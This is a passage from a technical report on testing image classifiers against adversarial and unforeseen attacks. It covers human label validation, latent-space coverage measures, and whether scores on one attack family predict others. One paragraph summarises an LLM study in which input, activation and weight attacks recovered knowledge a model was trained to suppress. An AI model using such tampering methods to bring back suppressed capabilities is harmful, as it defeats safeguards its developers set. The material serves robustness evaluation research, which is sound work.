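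One of the tested networks had a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on test digits would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, an excellent result by the standards of an ordinary robustness test. But it agreed with people's labels on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the true label.

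Training for robustness made this error more common. On the images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. A classifier that ignores real differences between classes can therefore score better on an attack family that contains many changed labels.

Inspecting only the failures misses errors hidden among the passes. In Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment, 299,256 digits passed without inspection. If the generator drew a 6 when asked for a 5 and the classifier answered "5", the test counted the answer as correct. If this happened in one pass out of 1,000, there would be 299 more genuine errors, and the error rate would rise from 0.22% to 0.32%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a share that large with 95% confidence requires inspecting about 3,000 randomly chosen passes and finding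 no hidden errors. At 1.7 seconds each, that takes 85 minutes.

### What to report

Raters should see failures, passes and unaltered images in random order, and choose the class themselves without seeing the intended label. The evaluator should then report three results:

1. **Raw failures:** the number of images tested, and the number on which the classifier disagreed with the original label.
2. **Validated failures:** the number of raw failures that raters still assign to the original class, divided by the same total. Disputed images get their own line.
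3. **Rater agreement:** Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The correction matters because two people who each accept 90% of images at random will agree 82% of the time. Ghobari and colleagues' two labellers scored 0.69.

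Suppose a test of 100,000 images produces 1,000 raw failures. Two raters both confirm 600, both reject 250 and disagree on 150, each accepting 75 of the disputed images. The raw failure rate is 1%. The validated rate is 0.6%, or 0.75% if all the disputed images count as failures. Kappa is 0.66.

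## Measuring how much of the family has been tested

An attack family with continuous parameters has infinitely many settings, so any finite set of tests covers 0% of them. Evaluators therefore divide the parameter space into a finite number of cells and define coverage as the share of cells that contain at least one test. Full coverage means only that every cell contains a test. The classifier may have failed those tests, and it may also fail at untested settings in the same cells.

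The coverage figure also depends on what the evaluator counts. For example, Metzen and colleagues' minivan test covered 6.6% of the combinations of named factors but 100% of the sets of three settings. A latent space has no list of settings, so the evaluator has to create one.

### Cutting the latent space into cells

Byun and Rayadurgam proposed a measure called k-section manifold combination coverage, which works as follows:

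1. Train a VAE with κ latent variables on images of the kind the classifier will see.
2. Cut the range of each variable into k bands of equal probability. For a standard normal variable and three bands, the cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43.
3. Encode each test image, taking the mean of the distribution that the encoder returns, and note the band of each latent number.
4. Count the different combinations of bands that occur, and divide by kᵏᵃᵖᵖᵃ, the number of possible combinations (k multiplied by itself κ times).

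If one variable controlled stroke thickness and another controlled slant, a suite with full coverage would include thin, medium and thick digits at every level of slant.

For handwritten digits, Byun and Rayadurgam used eight variables and three bands, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. They measured the coverage of EMNIST, which has 28,000 images of each digit, and compared it with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. The figures are in per cent:

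| Images | Manifold combination coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s (the lowest) | 14.1 | 73.3 |
| Only 4s (the highest) | 29.9 | 73.4 |
| All ten digits | 83.6 | 73.5 |
| MNIST training set | 88.8 | 73.5 |

Neuron coverage is nearly the same for a test suite of only 1s as for one with every digit. Byun and Rayadurgam measured association with the class label using Cramér's V, which is 0 if two categorical variables are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. It was 0.83 for the latent cells and 0.13 for neurons.

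The experiment shows that latent cells capture one property people care about, the class label, though this is the easiest such property to capture. It doesn't test whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures.

The missing cells are also hard to interpret. If the encoded digits followed the independent normal distributions that the bands assume, the 60,000 MNIST training images would reach 99.99% of the cells. They actually reached 88.8%, even though the VAE had learned from such images. Some of the empty cells may therefore correspond to no realistic digit, in which case a test suite containing only realistic digits could not reach 100%.

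### Pairs and triples instead of full combinations

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. Byun and Rayadurgam generated test digits with a VAE that had 32 latent variables. Dividing each variable into three bands gives 3³² ≈ 1.85 × 10¹⁵ cells, and testing one image per cell at a million images per second would take 59 years.

Software testers face the same problem in programs with many settings, and they usually compromise by using t-way testing. The tests must include every combination of levels for every group of t variables, but not every combination of all the variables. When t = 2, the 32 variables form 496 pairs with nine combinations each, so the tests need to cover only 4,464 combinations. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) gives the rationale that testing combinations of a few parameters can be highly effective at finding faults.

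Pairwise coverage is so much easier to reach that it says very little. Each image covers 496 of the 4,464 combinations at once. If the latent numbers are independent, a random image has a one-in-nine chance of covering any particular combination, so after n images the expected number still missing is

4,464 × (8/9)ⁿ

For n = 100 this is 0.03, so a hundred random images will almost certainly achieve full pairwise coverage. But suppose a classifier fails only when five particular variables are each in a particular band. This happens for one image in 243, so the hundred images have a 66% chance of missing the failure. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) makes a similar objection to a pairwise method, noting that inputs in real systems typically interact at much higher levels. Raising t to 3 gives 133,920 combinations, and about 400 random images would probably cover them all.

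### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, turned the idea into a more practical measure. They point out that an encoder returns a latent vector for any image, including static, so nonsense can raise coverage. Some latent variables also carry almost no information, and the bands at their edges stay empty whatever the evaluator does. Their version has five steps:

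1. Discard test images that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data.
2. Encode the rest, and ignore latent variables that carry almost no information.
3. Keep only latent vectors whose distance from the origin is typical. The permitted range contains 99.99% of a standard normal distribution.
4. Cut each remaining variable into bands of equal probability, usually 20.
5. Count the three-way combinations that the images reach, and divide by the number that are possible within the permitted range.

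A small example uses dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. With five variables, four bands each and t = 1, there are 20 bands to reach. The detector rejected one of four test images because it was entirely black, and the other three reached 11 bands, or 55%. Two more images, generated from latent vectors in the nine missing bands, brought coverage to 100%. Measuring coverage lets the evaluator see which tests to add, which is an advantage over only counting failures.

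Dola and colleagues could separate the effect of variety from that of the number of images because the true factors of dSprites are known. In one case, a suite with two of the six sizes had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. The more varied suite had higher coverage in 585 of 750 such comparisons. This did not hold reliably for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

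Suite size still matters a great deal, however. With 20 bands, any three variables have 8,000 combinations, and 10,000 images with independent, normally distributed latent numbers would reach

1 − (1 − 1/8,000)^10,000 ≈ 71%

of them, no matter how many latent variables there are. In one experiment, the 10,000 MNIST test images reached 59.3%. This doesn't mean that two-fifths of handwriting styles were missing, because even an ideal random sample of that size would leave 29% of the combinations empty.

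The same calculation weakens another of the paper's comparisons. Left-tilting digits alone reached 36.3% coverage, and Dola and colleagues present the drop from 59.3% as evidence that the measure detects a lack of variety. But a smaller suite would have lower coverage anyway. Halving an ideal random sample lowers its coverage from 71% to 46%, a proportional drop nearly as large. Evaluators should therefore always report the coverage of a random sample of the same size alongside that of the suite.

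Coverage also depends on the choice of VAE. Four VAEs for CIFAR-10 had between 11 and 63 informative variables, so they defined very different spaces, and the same test images had different coverage in each. Dola and colleagues recommend VAEs whose latent vectors closely follow a normal distribution. For ImageNet, they trained the VAE on photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, although the classifiers under test worked at 224 × 224, so their coverage measure can't detect variation in fine detail.

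The first step takes nearly all the computing time. Measuring the coverage of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took about three hours with the most accurate detector and 15 minutes with a faster one.

More recent work also generates the tests. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) chooses latent vectors that cover the required combinations, and can restrict them to rare regions of the latent space. It reports more varied tests than earlier methods and more success at finding failures on rare inputs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) reports 100% coverage for this method. The test generator can put an image in any cell on request, so that figure describes the generator and is not evidence about the classifier.

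### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each suite in a series by adding images to the previous one. Adding images can't reduce the number of cells reached or the number of misclassified images, so a correlation near 1 was practically guaranteed.

In *TEASMA*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) independently tested Input Distribution Coverage on eight combinations of network and dataset. They grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault, so that repeats of the same mistake did not inflate the count. Coverage was strongly related to the share of faults that a suite detected, but the relationship was usually far from linear and differed between networks. A coverage of 60% could therefore mean good fault detection for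 one network and poor detection for another. Even with a separate curve fitted for each network, predictions of the share of faults detected had a typical error of 18 percentage points. The suites also varied in size, so part of the relationship again comes from larger suites both covering more and detecting more faults.

A fairer test keeps the size fixed. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, started from large pools of images and selected up to 10,000 from each. One method picked images at random. Another went through the pool in random order and kept an image only if it reached a new latent cell. A third took the images on which the network was least certain, and a fourth combined the last two. The results for one type of network, ResNet-32, show the share of selected images that caused a failure, in per cent:

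| Pool | Random | New cells only | Least certain first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with corrupted digits | 11.0 | 7.6 | 40.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with corrupted images | 11.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 40.2 |
| Udacity driving scenes | 17.1 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |

Selecting for coverage did worse than chance on MNIST, made no difference on CIFAR-10, and helped a great deal on the driving scenes, where the network predicts a steering angle. The driving pool came from different surroundings than the training data, and Byun and colleagues suggest that coverage did well there because it favours unfamiliar images. On MNIST, many of the corrupted digits that caused failures may have fallen into the same few cells, so the method would have skipped them as duplicates.

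Selecting uncertain images found more failures on all three pools, and adding the coverage rule reduced the number. But a suite of uncertain images is deliberately unrepresentative, and it doesn't show how much of the input space went untested. Selecting by coverage produced more balanced suites. On a scale where 1 means the steering angles are distributed as in the training data, random driving suites scored about 0.64 and coverage-based ones between 0.76 and 0.81.

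### Lessons from neuron coverage

Neuron coverage has been studied for longer, with mostly discouraging results. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage is useful because a test can't find a bug in a line that it never runs. But in a neural network, nearly every neuron takes part in every calculation, and mistakes rarely come from a single neuron.

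Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested whether increasing neuron coverage produces better test suites. They took two well-known attacks and added a term to the objective that rewards activating more neurons. In most configurations, suites with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural, and pushed the network's predictions towards a few classes.

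*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the leading coverage criteria are also poor guides for choosing natural images that reveal faults, so the problem isn't limited to artificial images. Researchers are still trying to fix these criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) measures coverage using the distribution of each layer's outputs instead of single neurons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews that proposal.

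Only part of this criticism applies to input coverage. An attack can activate a new neuron with an unnatural pattern, whereas Input Distribution Coverage discards images that its detector classifies as unnatural. Latent cells also correspond much more closely to the content of images than neurons do. Nobody seems to have added a reward for latent coverage to an attack, as Harel-Canada and colleagues did for neuron coverage, so we don't know whether this would also make the attack worse.

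Another objection to both kinds of coverage is that high coverage may not mean that a suite will find adversarial failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that structural criteria define. It attributes the failures found in earlier high-coverage tests mainly to the adversarial search that produced the images. Latent cells are large, so a small pixel attack may not move an image out of its cell. A suite could therefore reach every latent cell without revealing that an ordinary network can fail on every image under such an attack.

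The evaluator can reduce this problem by running PGD on the latent vector in each cell instead of running a single test there. The projection step keeps the vector inside the cell. Coverage then counts the cells searched, and the evaluator also has the worst result found in each one. The search can still miss failures, and it won't cover changes that the generator can't make, such as most pixel noise.

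### Rotated axes and missing snow

Latent coverage also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Recall the digit generator that can be described equally well by slant (z₁) and thickness (z₂) or by the mixtures a and b, which are proportional to their sum and difference. Cut every variable into two bands at zero, and take four test images:

| Image (z₁, z₂) | Signs of z₁ and z₂ | Signs of a and b |
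|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | + + | + + |
| (0.5, 2) | + + | + − |
| (−2, −0.5) | − − | − − |
| (−0.5, −2) | − − | − + |

The four images cover 50% of the cells in the first description and 100% in the second, although the images, the generator and the classifier are the same in both.

An evaluator can check how much this matters by rotating the latent axes at random several times and recomputing the coverage. If the result ranges from 55% to 60%, the choice of axes makes little difference. If it ranges from 40% to 80%, a single figure is misleading. Named factors such as viewpoint and colour avoid the problem, because nobody would replace them with a mixture of the two.

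Even a stable figure measures coverage only of the generator's space. If the generator can't produce snow, a suite can reach 100% coverage without any images of snow. Input Distribution Coverage can make this gap harder to notice. If the evaluator adds real photographs of snow to the suite, a detector trained on photographs without snow may reject them as unlike its training data, and they would then add nothing to the coverage. The evaluator should therefore report how many images the detector rejected and look through a sample of them.

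### Coverage or a failure rate

Coverage and a failure rate can describe the same test very differently, as Byun and Rayadurgam's random test of the digit classifier shows. The test used 300,256 images from the generator with 32 latent variables. With each variable divided into three bands, the images reached at most one in six billion of the possible combinations across all 32 variables, but the first hundred images had probably reached every pairwise combination. These coverage figures reveal little about the classifier. The validated failure rate is more informative, at 0.22% with a margin of sampling error of only about 0.02 percentage points.

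A failure rate also stays the same when the latent axes rotate, as long as the test draws from the same distribution. It is the better measure to report whenever the evaluator can draw tests at random from a stated distribution and check their labels. Most users want to know how often the classifier will be wrong under the stated conditions, and the failure rate estimates this directly.

Coverage is more useful when those requirements aren't met. For example, a company may have inherited a folder of test photographs that isn't a random sample. The failure rate on those photographs describes only that folder, but coverage can still show which kinds of image are missing. Measuring coverage also requires no labels, so the evaluator can find and fill the gaps before paying people to label the images.

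Rare conditions are another reason to measure coverage. A latent value above 3 occurs in about one draw in 740, so 300 random tests have a two-in-three chance of including none. If such a value corresponds to a child lying in the road, the evaluator will want to test it even if it adds little to the average. Bands of equal probability don't help much. With three bands, a value of 3 falls in the same band as a value of 0.5, so the evaluator has to add a narrow band at each end.

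The two reports can also use the same tests. Suppose 300 random images produce no failures, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the overall failure rate. With three bands per variable, each pairwise combination contains about 33 of those images on average, which gives an upper limit of about 9% on its own failure rate. If 9% is too high for a particular combination, such as darkness with heavy blur, the evaluator can draw another 270 images from that combination and lower its limit to about 1%, provided the classifier gets them all right.

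## Testing whether the scores predict unseen attacks

Even a precise failure rate applies only to the distribution that the test draws from. The case for using a systematic family depends on the hypothesis that classifiers that do well on the family will also do well against attacks outside it. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

### Latent scores and clean accuracy

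*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky et al., 2020) measures latent and pixel robustness on the same classifiers. For the final version, the researchers used three datasets: MNIST, CelebA faces and LSUN scenes (bedroom or church exterior). They trained fifteen small networks on each dataset, three with each of five training recipes. Two of the recipes added visible random noise to the training images in place of adversarial training, which needs more computation. The noise made the face and scene networks several times harder to fool with pixel attacks.

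The latent test reconstructed real photographs with a generative model of the correct class, then ran PGD on the latent vector. These are the averages for CelebA:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest pixel change that caused an error (root mean square) | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 94.3% | 0.0023 | 22.0% |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0028 | 33.8% |
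| Ordinary augmentation | 96.3% | 0.0029 | 30.4% |
| Noise | 96.2% | 0.0118 | 26.6% |
| Noise and augmentation | 94.8% | 0.0128 | 24.2% |

Latent accuracy ranks the five recipes in the same order as clean accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, noise training made the necessary pixel change about four times larger but lowered latent accuracy by seven points. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0 between the pixel and latent columns, and also 0 for the LSUN averages.

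Across the individual face and scene networks, pixel robustness had a small positive correlation with the average latent distance to an error, but a negative one with the share of images still classified correctly after a latent attack of fixed size. Buzhinsky and colleagues call this inconclusive. In the first version of the paper, which covered only five classifiers per dataset, they claimed there was no positive association. The correlation was positive across the five existing networks they tested on ImageNet. However, fooling the one robust network took pixel changes about 14 times larger than fooling the next best, while its average latent distance was only 5% larger.

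These results are somewhat uncertain because nobody checked whether the altered images kept their labels, and roughly half of the smallest latent changes to faces left visible artefacts. However, a setting that gave cleaner faces produced the same order except that the last two recipes were swapped. The finding also fits Stutz and colleagues' argument that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation.

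If accurate classifiers tend to do better on most tests, a latent score could appear to predict performance on unseen attacks merely because it tracks accuracy. Building a generator would then give the evaluator no more information than an ordinary test set.

### How UA2 relates to Lp and average-case robustness

UA2, the average accuracy on ImageNet-UA's eight core attacks, allows a more direct test of whether one robustness score predicts another. Kaufmann and colleagues report that accuracy under Lp attacks correlates with UA2 among adversarially trained networks. But some networks with no Lp robustness also score well on UA2. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network with ordinary training, has 0.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack at 4/255 and a UA2 of 19.2%. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 has 38.9% accuracy under the same attack and a UA2 of 10.0%.

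From the accuracies published for ten networks, we can calculate that L∞ accuracy has a rank correlation of only 0.35 with UA2. Clean accuracy does slightly better, at 0.44. These figures are misleading on their own, because adversarial training raises L∞ accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, so each relationship partly hides the other. A partial correlation removes the effect of a third variable C from the relationship between A and B:

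r(A, B | C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Let A be L∞ accuracy, B be UA2 and C be clean accuracy. The rank correlation between L∞ and clean accuracy is −0.61, which gives

(0.35 + 0.61 × 0.44) / √((1 − 0.61²)(1 − 0.44²)) ≈ 0.87

Among networks with similar clean accuracy, L∞ accuracy predicts UA2 well. If we replace DINOv2's L∞ accuracy with the 0% it scored under AutoAttack's stronger attacks, the figure falls to 0.63. Neither value is precise, because there are only ten networks and Kaufmann and colleagues chose them largely because they were among the best. Still, scores from a new attack family have to predict unseen attacks better than accuracy under a plain Lp attack does, not just better than clean accuracy.

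Kaufmann and colleagues compared six versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which uses random corruptions to measure average-case robustness, and on their own eight attacks with and without optimisation. Calculated from their figures, the rank correlation between robustness on ImageNet-C and accuracy under the attacks is 0.89 without optimisation and −0.66 with it. The L2-trained version, for example, did worst of the six on ImageNet-C and best on UA2. A family tested with random draws may therefore predict performance in bad weather quite well but rank classifiers in nearly the reverse order for an attacker who optimises. The evaluator has to decide which kind of unseen attack the score is meant to predict.

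### A bound based on feature variation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a known attack should carry over to an unknown one. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage g, which turns those numbers into class scores. S(x) is the perturbation set known to the developer. T(x) is a larger, unforeseen set that contains S(x). The variation of h over T is

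V(h, T) = E over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

or the average, over images, of the largest difference in features that the attacker can create. If L_S and L_T are the expected worst-case losses over the two sets, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how much g can magnify a difference in features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores.

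The proof starts with the worst image in T(x), whose features differ from those of the original image x by no more than the largest difference within T(x). Its loss can therefore exceed the loss on x by at most ρσ times that largest difference. Because S(x) contains x, the worst loss in S(x) is at least as high as the loss on x. Averaging over all images gives the bound.

In practice the bound can be very loose. Dai and colleagues mostly treat the whole network as h, so σ is 1, and for cross-entropy ρ is √2. With a variation of 5, well within the range they measured, the loss could rise by up to 7.1. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so almost any result would satisfy the bound. Dai and colleagues warn that it may be a poor predictor of loss under unforeseen attacks.

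The developer also can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function s, a rising function for which s(V(h, S)) is at least V(h, T) for every feature extractor under consideration. Reducing variation over the known set S then lowers the upper bound on variation over the unknown set T. They prove that such a function exists for linear feature extractors and Lp attacks, under a condition on how unevenly the extractor stretches different directions. For neural networks they have only measurements. Across 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, a straight line with a slope of 1.72 was enough to serve as s when the L∞ budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255. When S was an L2 ball and T added an L∞ ball to it, the slope had to be 16.12. Small variation over one set is therefore much weaker evidence about some unseen sets than about others.

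The assumption that T contains S usually fails for attack families. For example, a snow attack doesn't include every change of lighting. The evaluator can satisfy the assumption by defining T as lighting and snow together, and the bound then covers snow as well. But calculating the bound requires the snow attack, which the evaluator doesn't have.

The theory led Dai and colleagues to add a penalty on feature variation to adversarial training and compare otherwise similar CIFAR-10 networks. One pair had 49.86% and 49.94% accuracy under the L∞ attack used in training. Under the worst of several broader attacks, including warping and recolouring, accuracy was 1.10% without the penalty and 14.72% with it. The network without the penalty had the higher clean accuracy (85.93% against 72.73%), so neither clean accuracy nor L∞ accuracy would have predicted which network did better under the broader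 attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues later added the same penalty to a different kind of adversarial training. UA2 rose from 26.2% to 29.5% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, again with some loss of clean accuracy. Feature variation may therefore be worth recording as a predictor, even though the bound is too loose to use.

### When the training resembles the test

A score can also predict held-out results merely because some classifiers trained on changes similar to those in both tests. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show how easily this happens in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on altered copies of the images, always leaving out motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Training with colour changes didn't help, but training with geometric changes such as shifts did. The training procedure sometimes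 overlaid several altered copies, and overlaying shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred.

To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe a transformation t by its average effect on the features of a trained network:

f(t) = average over images x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The distance from a training scheme to a test corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among many sampled training transformations. The measure uses the nearest sample because even a few relevant training examples can greatly reduce the error. In one experiment, the training set mixed images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, and the test images had impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

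They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images that the features represent it badly.

To test performance without the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from corruptions very different from the standard ones. Training schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still improved on the baseline. Their earlier success therefore came partly from the resemblance and partly from something more general.

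Excluding the exact held-out attacks from training is not enough to test whether an attack family's score predicts unseen attacks. If half the classifiers in a study trained on shifted images, and both the family and the held-out attacks contain blur, the two scores will agree mostly because they measure the effect of the same training. The evaluator should calculate the distances between the image changes used in training, the family and the held-out attacks, and report how well the family's score predicts the held-out score when all these distances are large.

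### Perturbing activations instead of images

Another proposal is to directly attack a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A small change to them might expose a weakness that some unknown input could also trigger. But some activation patterns correspond to no possible image.

Casper and colleagues trained networks on perturbed activations. These networks had better combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under eighteen held-out ImageNet-UA attacks than networks trained on perturbed pixels. This is evidence for the training method as a defence, but it doesn't establish that a network's score under activation attacks predicts its accuracy under the eighteen held-out attacks.

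Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested directly whether results on some attacks predict results on others, though on language models. They took 65 versions of a model trained to suppress certain knowledge and tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks on the input and six on the activations or weights. Success with several of the attacks on activations or weights correlated with success with the best input attack. Three principal components explained 89% of the variation in results across all eleven attacks, so the attacks had a lot in common. This is encouraging for the general idea that scores on some attacks can help predict scores on others.

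The internal attacks also tended to give pessimistic estimates, which can be useful when safety matters, but the margin was large. For the suppression method with the best overall score, the best input attack raised the model's accuracy on the suppressed material to 28%, and the best internal attack raised it to 66%. The sample is also effectively smaller than 65 versions, because 64 of them come from eight methods at eight successive stages of training, and stages of the same run resemble each other. These experiments don't test whether the result carries over to image classifiers.

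### A test that could fail

The studies suggest what a direct test of the hypothesis would need:

1. **Fix a panel of classifiers.** It should include different architectures and kinds of training, and clean accuracy should vary within each kind. Several stages of one training run count as one classifier. Record every augmentation and attack used in training.
2. **Score the panel three ways.** Use Lp attacks, a hand-picked suite and the sampled family, all on the same images and with the same total computation.
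3. **Commission held-out attacks.** People who have not seen the family write them, tune them on classifiers outside the panel, and check the labels of the altered images with human raters.
4. **Compare the rankings.** For each of the three scores, calculate the partial rank correlation with accuracy under the held-out attacks, controlling for clean accuracy.
5. **Leave out one kind of change at a time.** When predicting held-out warps, remove warping from the family and from the hand-picked suite. Repeat for lighting, weather and so on.
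6. **State beforehand what would count as failure.** Publish the analysis before anyone runs the held-out attacks.

Equal computation is hard to arrange. The eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA take about 740 gradient steps per image. If a pass through the generator takes four times as much computation as a pass through the classifier, each latent step takes five times as much as a pixel step, so the latent family gets only 148 steps for the same computation. Tuning should count as well, because otherwise the side that is tuned more will have an advantage.

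A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest advantage that would justify the extra work, say 0.1 in partial correlation over the better of the two rivals. The evaluator then resamples the panel many times to get a 95% interval for the advantage. If the whole interval lies below 0.1, the result counts against the proposal. If the whole interval lies above 0.1, the proposal passes. If the interval includes 0.1, the panel was too small to decide.

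Here is the calculation on a small scale. All the accuracies in this table are invented, and in per cent:

| Classifier | Clean | Lp attacks | Hand-picked suite | Sampled family | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 5 | 23 | 61 | 41 |
| B | 86 | 45 | 31 | 58 | 47 |
| C | 84 | 40 | 17 | 55 | 33 |
| D | 81 | 49 | 34 | 51 | 44 |
| E | 79 | 52 | 28 | 48 | 37 |
| F | 76 | 24 | 20 | 44 | 19 |
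| G | 72 | 37 | 12 | 36 | 22 |
| H | 68 | 33 | 25 | 39 | 28 |

The family and the hand-picked suite appear equally good, with a rank correlation of 0.76 with the held-out results. Clean accuracy alone reaches 0.74. Controlling for it separates the two:

| Score | Correlation with clean accuracy | Correlation with held-out accuracy | The same, controlling for clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp attacks | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
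| Hand-picked suite | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Sampled family | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The family comes last in this invented case. Its scores mostly repeat the clean accuracies, much as the latent scores did on CelebA. The hand-picked suite provides information that clean accuracy doesn't, such as the strength of D and the weakness of C.

Eight classifiers are too few to answer the question, though. The 95% interval around 0.28 runs from about −0.6 to 0.85 by the usual approximation. With 40 independent classifiers and a partial correlation of 0.5, it would still run from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Public leaderboards list enough networks for a larger panel, but many share an architecture or a training recipe, so they are not fully independent.

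Rank correlation also ignores the size of the accuracies. In the table, every classifier is 7 to 25 points less accurate on the held-out attacks than on the family. The evaluator should publish this gap next to the correlations, because the order of the classifiers may be enough for choosing between them but not for deciding whether any of them is safe to use.

Leaving out one kind of change at a time tests whether the family can predict robustness to kinds of change it doesn't contain. If it predicts held-out warps only when it contains other warps, it is a good test of warping, but the claim that it predicts unforeseen attacks is wrong. A poor result for one kind doesn't necessarily refute the proposal, since lighting may have little to do with geometry. But the published plan should include the rule for combining the results, because with five kinds of change, at least one will probably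 look good.

### After the family is public

All of this applies to classifiers whose developers weren't trying to raise their score on the attack family. Once the generator is public, developers can train on its images, and the score may no longer predict robustness to unseen attacks.

In the early version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against L∞ attacks of increasing size, and compared each network's score under L∞ attacks with its average score under six other attacks. Both scores rose as the size of the training attacks increased from 1 to 4 levels out of 255. From 4 to 16, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average on the other attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Choosing between these two networks by L∞ score alone would therefore have favored the one that did worse on average against the other attacks.

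An attacker does not have to stay on the manifold. Lin and colleagues' network trained on latent attacks failed almost completely under pixel attacks, so its latent robustness would not have hindered an attacker who could alter individual pixels. The family's score is relevant to such an attacker only if networks that are robust on the manifold also tend to be robust off it, and the evidence from Buzhinsky and colleagues is not promising.

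Evaluators can replace the generator regularly, so that a developer who has trained on one generator's quirks loses that advantage on the next. But generators trained on similar photographs share many quirks and gaps. Scores from different generators also aren't directly comparable, so the evaluator would have to run a fixed set of reference classifiers on both to see how much of any change came from the generator.

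Hidden samples are easier to arrange. The evaluator publishes the rule but keeps the particular photographs, directions and step sizes secret. Developers can still train on other samples generated by the rule, and repeated submissions leak information about the hidden ones. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 50%, to a hidden test of 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Limiting submissions and testing the winner on fresh samples would remove most of this bias.

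The evaluator can also run off-manifold attacks alongside the family and report the results separately. Doing so would have immediately exposed the weakness of Lin and colleagues' network. But these extra tests include only off-manifold attacks that somebody has already thought of, so part of the test is again a hand-picked list.

Held-out attacks also become less useful once they are published, because developers can train on them, so each new round of the test needs new ones. The panel should then include some classifiers whose developers trained on the public family. If those classifiers do much worse on the new attacks than their family scores predict, the score no longer predicts robustness to unseen attacks for classifiers trained on the family, even if the first panel showed an excellent correlation.
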